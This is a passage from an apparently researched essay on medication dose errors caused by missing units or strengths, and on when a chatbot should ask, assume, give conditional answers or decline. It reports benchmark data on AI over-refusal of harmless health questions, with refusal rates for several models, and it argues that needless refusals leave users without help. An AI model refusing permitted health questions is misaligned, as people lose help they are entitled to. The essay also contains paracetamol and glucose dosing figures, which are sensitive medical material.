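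The evidence for this practice is indirect. Some of the best comes from another part of Wheeler's thesis, where he collected used syringes from an intensive care unit for three weeks and measured their contents. All five magnesium syringes were four to five times too strong. Four nurses had prepared them, and a colleague had countersigned each one.

Wheeler traced the problem to the ampoule's packaging, which gave the strength as 5 g in 10 mL and, in much smaller print, as about 2 mmol per mL. He thinks the nurses drew up 20 g where the protocol called for 20 mmol. 20 g is about 80 mmol, and diluting it to 60 mL gives 1.33 mmol/mL, the mean he measured. The intended 20 mmol would have given 0.33 mmol/mL. Three of the five labels didn't state a final volume, so he couldn't rule out that someone had made those mixtures stronger on purpose.

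A countersignature adds little if both people read the same ampoule the same way and neither writes down the conversion. After the unit introduced a prescription form with explicit instructions for preparing the syringe, the average strength of 25 new samples fell to about one and a half times the expected value. This was a before-and-after comparison in one unit, and the form did more than display a calculation, so the result supports the general idea rather than the exact practice.

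*Medication Dosing Safety for Pediatric Patients* (2020), a set of recommendations for ambulance services, favours doses calculated in advance, in millilitres, at the concentration the service stocks. Dosing apps also do the calculation for clinicians, and simulated resuscitations of children suggest that they reduce errors. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, nurses made errors in 14 of the 20 infusions they prepared by their usual methods, one of them by a factor of more than 50, and in none of the 20 they prepared with an app. A later trial at several centres, *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, found a smaller benefit, with preparation errors falling from 45.7% to 21.2%. Adrenaline took about ten seconds longer with the app.

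A precalculated volume is easy to use but correct for only one concentration. If an assistant replies "give 6 mL" and the parent has a stronger bottle than it assumed, the parent can't tell from the answer that the dose is too high. The longer answer "6 mL of the 50 mg/mL syrup, for a 20 kg child" lets the parent check the concentration against the label.

### Reading orders back and calling the prescriber

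When a doctor gives an order aloud, the nurse can write it down and read it back for the doctor to confirm or correct. This catches "fifty" heard as "fifteen", and it also catches a missing unit or route if the nurse states the one the doctor left out. Ro (2025), in *Wrong-Route Errors Associated With Epinephrine to Treat Severe Type I Allergic Reactions*, recommends read-back after Pennsylvania hospitals reported cases in which staff injected adrenaline into a vein instead of a muscle. Verbal orders were among the contributing factors. Ro doesn't estimate how many errors read-back prevents, and the case for it is mostly that it makes sense and takes little effort.

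Read-back works only if the first speaker knows the correct quantity and unit. A prescriber who wrongly believes that the dose is 20 units will confirm "20 units". An assistant can do something similar by restating the question with the missing part filled in, as in "I'm taking this as 25 mmol/L", but someone who has never noticed which unit their meter uses may just agree.

Health workers can ask parents to explain or demonstrate the dose, a method known as teach-back. Healio reports that teach-back significantly reduces dosing errors when combined with a demonstration of the measuring tool. An assistant could use this method by asking the parent which line on the syringe they are going to fill to.

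A pharmacist who receives an unclear order can phone the prescriber. The semaglutide prescriber, for example, intended 0.25 mg but wrote 25 units. A pharmacist with a 5 mg/mL vial could work out that 25 units is 1.25 mg, five times the usual starting dose, and ask the prescriber, who could quickly confirm the intended dose. There seems to be no good estimate of how many errors these calls prevent.

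The call is valuable because it goes to the person who chose the dose. The pharmacists who swapped millilitres for teaspoons also meant to help, but they guessed instead of asking.

### Dose limits and alert fatigue

Prescribing software can compare each order with a stored maximum and warn the doctor or block the order. Some infusion pumps do the same with the rate a nurse enters. These limits are good at catching gross errors if the software has the right patient details. For example, a 6 kg baby might need 90 mg of paracetamol, and a tenfold error would make it 900 mg. A limit based on the baby's weight would catch this error, but a limit meant for adults, who commonly take 1,000 mg, would not.

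*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American review of safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that computerised ordering with this kind of support reduces medication errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents harm to patients. One reason may be that doctors dismiss so many of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the available studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. These alerts were about drug interactions, so the figure may not apply to alerts about dose limits.

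The usual explanation for overridden alerts is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. An override rate can't establish this by itself, because many overrides are correct. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether fatigue was present. The paper proposes looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Fewer alerts would help if doctors are fatigued, but if they underestimate one kind of danger, removing alerts could make things worse and a clearer warning would do more good.

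The strictness of a software alert also makes a difference. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital whose system has three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). This isn't a clean comparison, because the hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels. The low rate for reminders is more informative than the high rate for mandatory alerts, which is to be expected.

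Telling the user to consult a doctor in every answer about medicines is probably an assistant's equivalent of those reminders. Clarifying questions could also become like those reminders if an assistant asked them about everything. The hospital study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not have, warnings for wrong doses, and reminders only for low-risk problems. An assistant could limit its interruptions in a similar way.

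### What an assistant can copy

Each of these practices has a rough counterpart among an assistant's options, and each loses something on the way.

| Practice | Assistant's closest option | What the assistant lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One unit on the label | Fixed units, such as mL and mg/mL, with no spoons or ratios | Control over what the bottle and measuring tool show |
| Calculation beside the dose | Stated assumption, such as "for a 20 kg child" | A trained colleague to check it |
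| Read-back | Stated assumption, such as "I'm taking this as mmol/L" | A speaker who is sure to know what they meant |
| Pharmacist's call | Clarifying question | The prescription and a way to reach the prescriber |
| Blocked order | Refusal to approve the dose | Any power to stop the user |

Fixed units transfer best to language models because they require no extra effort from the user and an assistant can use them in every answer. They could still cause problems if a parent's measuring tool had no millilitre marks, but that seems uncommon. Healio cites a survey of 58 measuring devices from pharmacies around Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 2012, in which 79% showed both millilitres and teaspoons and another 12% showed only millilitres.

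Of these safeguards, the clarifying question loses the most effectiveness when a chatbot asks it instead of a pharmacist. A pharmacist has the prescription and the product, often has the patient's record, and can speak to the person who chose the dose. A chatbot sees only what the user types and can ask only the user, who was unsure in the first place. Since parents are often wrong about the prescribed dose, it is better to ask them to copy the strength and directions exactly from the label. If the label itself is wrong, the user can find out only by calling the pharmacy or prescriber.

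An assistant's refusal also protects patients less. When software blocks an order or a pharmacist declines to dispense, the patient doesn't get the drug. But when an assistant refuses to answer, the user usually has the medicine already and still has to decide how much to take.

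## When should an assistant ask, state an assumption, answer for each case, or decline?

A parent writes, "My son weighs 10 kg and has a fever. How much liquid paracetamol should I give him?" The usual dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so he needs 150 mg. But the parent has to measure the dose in millilitres, which depends on the strength of the liquid, and hasn't said what the strength is. An assistant could ask for the strength, assume one and say so, give a volume for each strength, or decline to answer. Each option has some drawback for the parent, even if it is only a minute's delay. It is sensible to choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the total harm or trouble from the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

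### One dose, six strengths

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, comes in liquids of very different strengths. For each liquid, this table gives the volume that contains 150 mg and the dose the boy would get if his parent measured 4.7 mL, the correct volume for the American product.

| Strength | Where pharmacies sell it | Volume for 150 mg | Dose from 4.7 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 mg/mL (120 mg per 5 mL) | New Zealand | 6.25 mL | 11 mg/kg |
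| 32 mg/mL (160 mg per 5 mL) | United States, Canada | 4.7 mL | 15 mg/kg |
| 48 mg/mL | Australia | 3.1 mL | 23 mg/kg |
| 50 mg/mL (250 mg per 5 mL) | New Zealand | 3 mL | 24 mg/kg |
| 80 mg/mL | Canada | 1.9 mL | 38 mg/kg |
| 100 mg/mL | Australia | 1.5 mL | 47 mg/kg |

American stores used to sell the strongest product too. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* explains that infant drops contained 80 mg per 0.8 mL (100 mg/mL) or 80 mg/mL, while the liquid for older children contained 160 mg per 5 mL. Selling both made overdoses more likely, and in 2011 many manufacturers voluntarily switched the infant product to the weaker strength. *Over-The-Counter (OTC) Medicines*, an American consumer safety page, says companies now make only that strength but warns that old drops may still be in medicine cabinets.

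Other countries still sell concentrated drops. In Australia, Healthdirect's *Paracetamol Children's Infant Drops 1 Month to 2 Years (Apohealth)* lists a 100 mg/mL product, and Panadol gives the same strength for its baby drops. Healthdirect's *Panadol Children's Drops 1 Month to 2 Years* confirmed in October 2026 that pharmacies there sell the Panadol drops without a prescription. Healthdirect lists the 48 mg/mL liquid for children aged 5 to 12. In New Zealand, the medicines regulator Medsafe (2019) tells pharmacists to check which of the country's two strengths they are dispensing. In Canada, Kenvue's *Infants' TYLENOL Drops For 0-23 Months* contain 80 mg/mL. When children's medicines ran short in Alberta, the province's poison service took more calls about overdoses, and the Alberta College of Pharmacy reported that converting between the 80 mg/mL drops and the weaker liquid often confused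 parents.

A single paracetamol dose of 47 mg/kg is about three times the recommended dose but would probably do no lasting damage. Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Paracetamol poisoning* recommends assessing a child who has swallowed more than 200 mg/kg at once. The danger comes from repeating the dose, which a parent following a written answer is likely to do while the child has a fever. Four such doses a day come to 188 mg/kg, and the hospital's guideline recommends consulting a toxicologist if a child gets more than 150 mg/kg a day for two days. *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children* suggests a lower limit of 75 mg/kg a day for repeated doses in children under six.

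A very similar case happened in India. Shivbalan, Sathiyasekeran and Thomas (2010), in *Therapeutic misadventure with paracetamol in children*, describe an 18-month-old girl who weighed 10.2 kg. Her mother didn't know that the paracetamol liquid was concentrated (125 mg/mL) and gave her six 5 mL doses, one every four hours. That came to 367 mg/kg in a day. The girl was lethargic and vomiting when she reached hospital, but recovered after treatment with the antidote.

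### The value of asking

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which country the parent lives in, and treats the bottle as either ordinary (24 or 32 mg/mL) or strong (100 mg/mL), with a probability p = 0.02 that it is strong. The unit of loss is the trouble of answering one question, so asking has a loss of c = 1, and an overdose has a loss of L = 1,000. Some parents will misread the label, so a reply is wrong with probability e = 0.05.

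If 1,000 parents send this message and the assistant silently assumes an ordinary bottle, it tells them all to give 4.7 mL, and the 20 children whose parents have a strong bottle get three times the right dose. The total loss is 20,000, or pL = 20 per parent. If the assistant first asks every parent for the strength, one of those 20 parents reports it incorrectly, so one child still gets an overdose. The total loss is 1,000 for the nuisance of asking and 1,000 for the overdose, or c + peL = 2 per parent.

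The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning a missing value before acting. Here the reply cuts the expected harm from 20 to 1, so it is worth 19. That is far more than the 1 it costs, and the assistant should ask. In general, if a is the answer the assistant gives, v the missing value and r the user's reply, then

value of information = minₐ Σᵥ P(v) · loss(a, v) − Σᵣ P(r) · minₐ Σᵥ P(v | r) · loss(a, v)

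The first term is the expected loss from the best answer the assistant can give now. The second is the expected loss if it waits for a reply and then gives the best answer for that reply. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea from 1960s decision theory to language models. The model estimates the value of several possible questions, asks the one whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

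If no reply could change the decision, the two terms are equal and the question has no value. For example, when a user reports a blood sugar of 100, the unit can be determined without asking, so the question would only be a nuisance. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about assistants that offer help unprompted.

Strictly, the first term should use the best available guess, and an assistant could guess more cautiously than 4.7 mL by telling everyone to give 1.5 mL, which is safe from any bottle in the table. But 98% of the children would then get a third of the dose or less, and their parents might give more when the fever didn't come down. If each underdose is a loss of 10, the average loss under this policy is 9.8 per parent. Asking is still much better, with an average loss of about 2.5, which arises because a few parents with an ordinary bottle will wrongly report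 a strong one and give too little.

A simpler rule would be to ask whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold, but this ignores the consequences of a wrong answer. In the paracetamol example, the assistant is already 98% sure that the bottle is ordinary, so under most thresholds it would answer "4.7 mL" without asking. *INFOGATHERER* (2026), a system that asks follow-up questions about medical and legal problems, uses roughly this rule. It asks until the probability of its leading answer passes a fixed threshold, and abstains if it runs out of turns first.

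Dong and colleagues tested this difference with a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. The penalty per question was the same in both, but their method kept asking about the diagnoses for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold they found. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ambiguous factual questions. A version of the system that tried only to reduce uncertainty was about as accurate as the version that considered the value of the answer, but with one of the models tested it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

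### Comparing the responses

The assistant could instead state an assumption, such as "For the 160 mg per 5 mL liquid, give 4.7 mL." This prevents the overdose only if the parent checks the label, which happens with probability q. The expected loss is p(1 − q)L, or 20 × (1 − q). That is below the 2 for asking only if q is over 0.9, and if the parents who check misread the label as often as those who reply to a question, q has to be about 0.95. That is a high rate for a phrase that a tired parent can skip. A question is harder to skip because the parent doesn't get a volume until they answer it.

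Nguyen-Hien and colleagues studied a related choice between asking first and answering at once in the hope that the user will correct any mistake. Their simulated users corrected every answer they judged to have missed their meaning, so it made sense that the system asked fewer questions. I would not apply that result to doses.

A parent who reads "4.7 mL" cannot tell that the dose is wrong for their bottle, and once the child is ill, a correction comes too late. Relying on users to correct mistakes makes more sense when they can recognise a bad answer on sight, as with a badly worded email.

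Reading a conditional answer takes some effort, say k = 0.5, and the parent may pick the wrong line, say with probability m = 0.1. Declining sends the parent elsewhere, and the added time and worry might amount to d = 5. Some parents will guess instead, and if a fraction g = 0.2 of them give the ordinary volume, their children face the same risk as under the silent default.

| Response | Expected loss | With the illustrative numbers |
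|---|---|---|
| Silent default | pL | 20 |
| Stated assumption | p(1 − q)L | 10, if q = 0.5 |
| Declining | d + pgL | 9 |
| Conditional answer | k + pmL | 2.5 |
| Clarifying question | c + peL | 2 |

The gap between 2 for the question and 2.5 for the conditional answer is too small to mean anything, because the inputs are invented. If parents picked the wrong line 5% of the time instead of 10%, the conditional answer would be better than the question. The silent default is eight times as bad as the conditional answer and ten times as bad as the question, and only a large change in the inputs would close those gaps.

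An assistant can also combine answering for each case with asking: "If the label says 160 mg per 5 mL, give 4.7 mL. If it says 100 mg per mL, give 1.5 mL. If it says anything else, tell me what it says before you give any." Most parents can use this answer immediately, and only those with an unusual bottle need to reply before giving a dose.

### What changes the result

The severity of the harm matters most. With the other numbers fixed, asking is better than silently assuming a default whenever L is above about 53, so the assistant only has to judge whether the harm from a wrong assumption is more than 53 times as bad as the trouble of answering a question. A paracetamol overdose is clearly that bad, but using the wrong size of egg in a recipe isn't.

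The probability of the dangerous reading matters just as much, and it varies greatly by country. If the assistant knows that the parent is in the United States, the probability p of a 100 mg/mL bottle might be 0.001. The expected loss is then 1 for the silent default and 1.05 for asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Stating an assumption is the best choice, with an expected loss of only 0.5 even if half the parents ignore it. The same message calls for a different response in Australia, where p might be 0.5 because a 10 kg child is typically about a year old and the concentrated drops are for children up to two. The expected loss would be 500 for the silent default and 26 for asking.

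Conditional answers work best when there are only a few plausible readings. An assistant can cover two blood sugar units in one sentence, but six strengths of paracetamol need a table, and if the child's weight is also missing, four possible weights would bring it to 24 lines. A parent is more likely to read the wrong line in a longer table. With that many lines, it is easier for the assistant to ask for the strength, the weight and the time of the last dose in one message.

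The burden of a question also depends on how hard it is to answer. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages that exceed a word limit. Neither method distinguishes a question about the bottle a parent is holding from an equally long one that requires the parent to weigh a screaming toddler.

Some users never reply, perhaps because they close the chat or because the assistant is part of a service that sends only one answer. A question that gets no reply is in effect a refusal, with a loss of about 9 in this example. If more than about 7% of parents left without answering, asking alone would do worse than the conditional answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses this by training an assistant on simulated users whose willingness to answer is limited and unknown to the assistant.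 A later section covers how real users respond to questions, but not knowing whether a user will reply is a good reason to include something useful in the same message as the question.

### Emergencies

Asking also causes delay. This hardly matters with a mild fever, but someone whose blood sugar is 25 mg/dL can lose consciousness while the assistant waits for a reply. The assistant should start with advice that is right under every interpretation and ask for the missing value in the same message, so that the user can act without waiting.

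If a user reports a blood sugar of 25, getting medical help is right whichever unit they mean. So is holding off on insulin until they know the unit, because a short delay does little harm if the level is high, but a dose could be fatal if it is low. The German diabetes information service diabinfo advises against injecting either insulin or glucagon when it isn't clear whether someone's blood sugar is high or low.

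Sugar is the difficult part because it is the right treatment for only one of the readings, but withholding it when the level is low is much worse than giving it when the level is high. First aid organisations advise giving it if in doubt. St John Ambulance Australia's *Diabetes emergency* (2025) explains that sugar can save a life if the level is low and "will not cause undue harm" if it is high. British Red Cross' *First aid for a diabetic emergency* and American Red Cross' *Diabetic Emergencies* give much the same reason. If the harm from an untreated low is scored at 1,000 and the harm from an unnecessary sugary drink at 10, giving the drink is better whenever the chance of a low is more than about 1%.

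This advice is for a bystander who can't find out the level. Someone holding a meter usually can, and they should avoid sugar if the unit is mmol/L. A good reply might therefore be: "25 is an emergency in either unit, so call for medical help now and don't take any insulin yet. Does your meter show mg/dL or mmol/L? If you can't tell, and you are awake and able to swallow, have a sugary drink." The condition about being awake and able to swallow is essential because an unconscious person can choke, and diabinfo warns against putting anything in their mouth.

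A coherent message is some evidence that the writer's blood glucose isn't 25 mg/dL, since many people would be too confused to type at that level. Relying on this would be risky, because a relative may be typing.

The same approach works for less urgent questions. If a parent has already given 5 mL of paracetamol from an unknown bottle and asks whether that was too much, "don't give any more until we've checked the label" is right whatever the strength of the medicine.

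### The case for and against declining

Declining makes sense when the user's reply to a clarifying question wouldn't help, such as when the parent has poured the medicine into an unlabelled bottle and is guessing at the strength. In the example above, declining is better than asking once replies are wrong more than 40% of the time. Declining also makes sense when a compounded drug's vial has no concentration on it, or when the assistant is likely to get the calculation wrong even with all the values. A useful refusal still gives the user something to do, such as "Don't give any of this until a pharmacist has identified it."

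Declining is risky because the user may go ahead anyway, like the semaglutide patient who got no clear instructions, searched online and took an overdose. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that people who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources.

Their benchmark measures over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. They collected 2,306 harmful health-related prompts from existing datasets and had a language model, Kimi K2, rewrite them as harmless requests that still sounded suspicious. Seven moderation models then judged the results, and the team kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four of the seven considered harmless. The prompts cover seven categories, including drug abuse, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. The team gave them to 30 models and used keywords to identify refusals. These are some of the refusal rates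 on the hardest 1,000 or so prompts:

| Model | All categories | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Meditron-7B (a medical model) | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These rates are high partly because a prompt counted as hard only if at least 10 of the 30 models refused it. Some of the prompts are also strange. One asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making skin images support a false account of a mole. Parents don't write like this, and it is debatable whether the request is harmless. Since every prompt began as a harmful request, the benchmark can show that many models refused too readily when a health question sounded suspicious, but it doesn't measure how often they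 would refuse an ordinary question with a missing strength.

Keyword matching may also overstate the problem, because a reply can begin with "I can't" and still give useful help. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge whether replies were helpful, and GPT-5 scored well despite its many refusals, which suggests that some refusals were only partial. *OR-Bench* (2024), the general benchmark that inspired theirs, calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason.

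Models refuse plainer requests much less often. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a care robot, and they refused 11.9% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 still refused 33.5%, though newer models are now in use.

A low refusal rate isn't a good goal by itself, though. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it was also worse than the GPT models at rejecting the harmful ones. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that the answers are right, since a model could answer "4.7 mL" to every parent and never refuse.

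### Can anyone estimate the losses?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers this approach requires. There is no agreed figure for how much worse an overdose is than having to answer a question, and the assistant can't look up how many of the parents who send this message have the stronger medicine.

Exact figures often aren't necessary, however. If an overdose is a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, asking is still better, with an expected loss of 1.1 compared with 2 for the silent default. The silent default becomes better only when the probability of an overdose times its loss falls to about 1, compared with 20 in the example. When two responses have similar expected losses, as the question and the conditional answer do, the choice doesn't matter much. Developers could also work out the comparison in advance for common drugs and readings, with help from pharmacists, rather than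 leave it to the model in each conversation.

The probabilities are a more serious problem than the losses. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate when they guessed animals but less so when they diagnosed diseases. Their method also did worse than simpler ones when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty they tried, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

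A model may also miss the dangerous interpretation entirely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system has a language model propose possible meanings of the user's request, and it used five in the question-answering test. If an assistant's list of strengths contains only 24 and 32 mg/mL, it will calculate that the question is hardly worth asking, however accurately it estimates the harm. A maintained list of the strengths sold in each country could probably fix this.

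### Do questions shift work to the user?

People use an assistant to save effort, and answering its questions takes effort. In the example, that effort is wasted for 980 of the 1,000 parents, who have an ordinary bottle and would have been fine with the first answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that too many questions frustrate people and erode their trust, and that answering some questions would reveal sensitive information. They think users should be free to decline a question or go ahead without answering it.

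The expected-loss comparison already includes this burden as c. Even if c were 10 instead of 1 for each question, the expected loss from asking would be 11, still below the silent default's 20. The silent default also leaves the user to discover that the answer depends on the medicine's strength, and most parents won't know to look. Reading a label is a small task by comparison, and the parent should do it before measuring a dose anyway.

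The objection is stronger against habitual questions than against a single question. If an assistant asks about everything, people may start to answer without looking, as clinicians do when they dismiss alerts. If this raised the share of wrong replies from 5% to 30%, the expected loss from asking about the paracetamol would rise from 2 to 7. Some of the harm from the pointless question about a blood sugar of 100 would therefore come later, when the assistant asks about something that matters.

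## What do AI developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI (2025) already tells its models to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", though it puts no numbers on either. The instruction appears in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since then. It published the latest version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says the guidance has been reorganised around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent. The revision also adjusts some default behaviours (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar.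 The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention clarifying questions. The general approach has therefore probably survived, but the rules and examples below are from October 2025 and the current wording may differ.

### When OpenAI wants a question

The assistant should first try to fill a gap from context or a trusted source, such as a file or a web search, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. If the missing detail is trivial, it should state an assumption that the user can correct. In general it should attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would cost too much or the request is too unclear. OpenAI illustrates the rule with examples like these:

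| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Write a Valentine's card to my husband | Ask what kind of card the user has in mind |
| Name some popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| Who is on the Giants' roster? | Ask which team, or rely on a remembered preference |
| Translate this Python code to JavaScript, code only | Choose a runtime environment and name it in a code comment |
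| What is this pill for? (with a blurry photo of the bottle) | Ask for the name of the medicine |

Of these examples, the pill bottle is the closest to a question about a dose. OpenAI counts two other replies to it as violations, "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. But it is an easy case, because a blurred label is much easier to notice than a missing unit.

Under this rule, an assistant that receives the 25 should ask for the unit, because the wrong assumption could kill someone. For a reading of 100, it can assume mg/dL. Both responses are right, but they depend on the assistant realising that there are two units and that the difference matters. OpenAI leaves both points to the model's judgment and sets no threshold for when a wrong assumption would be too harmful to risk.

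The assistant also has to judge whether it has enough context to infer the unit. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If a user once mentioned living in Sydney, mmol/L is more likely. But the user may have moved since, or may be typing for a relative who bought a meter abroad, so the assistant should still ask which unit a reading of 25 is in.

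Another passage of the 2025 document fits the emergency better. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can" and state its assumptions and any questions. For the 25, an answer such as "get medical help and don't take insulin yet" is robust because it is right in either unit.

### A rule that is easy to override

OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Guidelines have the least authority, and even an implicit cue, such as the user's tone, can override them. The rule on clarifying questions is a guideline, while the passage about robust answers is part of a root rule.

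A company that builds a diabetes app on one of OpenAI's models can therefore tell the model never to ask questions. That instruction is reasonable for an app that writes greeting cards, but it's more worrying for one that answers questions about medicines. A parent who types "quick, how many mL?" has arguably implied that the model should skip clarifying questions, but is also the user who most needs to be asked one.

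OpenAI's honesty rule offers some protection because it is a user-level rule, one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. By default, the assistant must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that considers both units, picks mg/dL and doesn't mention the choice has arguably broken this rule. The rule doesn't protect users when the model never thought of mmol/L, because the model hasn't deliberately withheld anything.

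OpenAI also ranks possible answers, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. If a model silently picks a default reading of the 25, its answer will be either the best of these or the worst. The ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so a model can't use it alone to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The model also has to estimate the harm, as in the paracetamol example.

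### Chat, software and agents

OpenAI encourages the assistant to ask clarifying questions only in conversations with a person. When another program will read the output, the assistant should produce exactly what the developer requested and proceed "even if there is some ambiguity in the query".

Suppose a clinic's software sends a model the text "glucose 25" and accepts only "low", "normal" or "high" in reply. A clarifying question would break the program, so the rule favours guessing. The default to answer first then conflicts with safety, and no user sees the exchange or can correct it.

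The same document includes two ways around this. If the required format includes a way to refuse, the model should use it, and developers can give the model a separate function for asking questions. Both work only if the developer anticipated the problem. In the clinic's case, adding "unit missing" as a fourth permitted answer would be enough.

Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, must agree with the user on what they may do and when they must pause. OpenAI wants this agreement to resolve the uncertainties about the user's goals that matter most. It also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", the same worry as alert fatigue among doctors. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should be cautious and minimise irreversible harm.

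An agent that copies home glucose readings into a medical record should find out which unit the meter uses before making the first entry. If it records a reading of 25 as mmol/L when the meter uses a different unit, a doctor might later adjust someone's insulin based on the wrong value. Asking once at the start would cover every later reading from the same meter.

### Medical advice and wrong doses

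On medical, legal and financial matters, OpenAI wants the assistant to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. The assistant should add a short disclaimer or recommend professional help where appropriate. In OpenAI's medical example, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. A good answer explains that a drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, lists other causes, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop, is a violation.

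It isn't clear how this rule applies to someone whose blood sugar is 25 mg/dL. "Take 15 g of glucose now" is definitive advice by ordinary standards, but it's also what the person needs. OpenAI separately commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which favours the direct instruction. A conditional answer seems to satisfy both rules, since it explains what the reading would mean in each unit and lets the user check the meter. A disclaimer alone wouldn't help the user decide whether to take sugar.

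This rule has developer-level authority, so a company that makes software for doctors can explicitly switch it off, but an ordinary user can't.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of a risk it calls "execution errors", where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. The remedies include avoiding factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. Clarifying questions appear under a different risk, "misaligned goals", where the assistant misunderstands what the user wants.

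Many of the errors in earlier sections fit neither description. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give without stating the strength and the assistant replies "4.7 mL", it has understood the goal and its arithmetic may be correct. The dose is wrong because a value was missing. A developer who treated wrong doses only as execution errors might improve the model's arithmetic and drug knowledge, which would not help this parent. OpenAI may have changed this classification, since Mowshowitz lists a new risk taxonomy among the October 2026 revisions.

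### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it wants them to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It treats over-caution as a real harm, including needless caveats and refusals that cite unlikely dangers. It wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, and suggests that Claude might be more forthcoming about maximum doses of medicines when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor.

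The number 25 without a unit is ambiguous by most standards, so Claude should ask what it means. But Anthropic relies on the model's judgment even more than OpenAI does, and a model that identifies only one meaning won't treat the message as ambiguous.

A more useful suggestion in the constitution is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across the whole group, since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Anthropic offers this mainly as a way to think about misuse, but it works just as well for units. Some of the people who write "my blood sugar is 25" have American meters and others don't, so assuming either unit without saying so endangers some of them.

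Anthropic's system prompts are more specific. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. In the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model to do its best to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. Anthropic revises these prompts as it releases new models, so these instructions may not apply to later versions.

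This is sensible for most requests, since people dislike being interviewed before they get any help. With the blood sugar reading of 25, though, the prompt permits both a risky reply and a safe one. If the model opens with "Your blood sugar is dangerously low, so take 15 g of glucose" and asks for the unit in the last line, a frightened user may take the glucose before reaching the question. If it opens with advice that is right in either unit, the user loses nothing by reading the answer first.

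The syrup question lacks three values, so a model limited to one question per reply would need three rounds of messages to get them. The model could avoid this by counting "What does the label say, what does she weigh, and when did she last have any?" as one question, though that interprets the rule loosely.

Microsoft's *Design interaction behavior*, a guide for designers, has the same tension. It recommends asking one clarifying question at a time, but also requesting the minimum set of missing details needed to continue the task. It advises against broad prompts such as "Can you provide more context?" when a specific question would do. For the reading of 25, that means asking "mg/dL or mmol/L?" instead of "Can you tell me more about your reading?"

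Microsoft also says that if the assistant can't ask, it should state in its output what is missing. For the clinic's software, this is better than OpenAI's default, because the program would receive "unit missing" instead of a guess. It also suits services that send only one reply.

### Rules and behaviour

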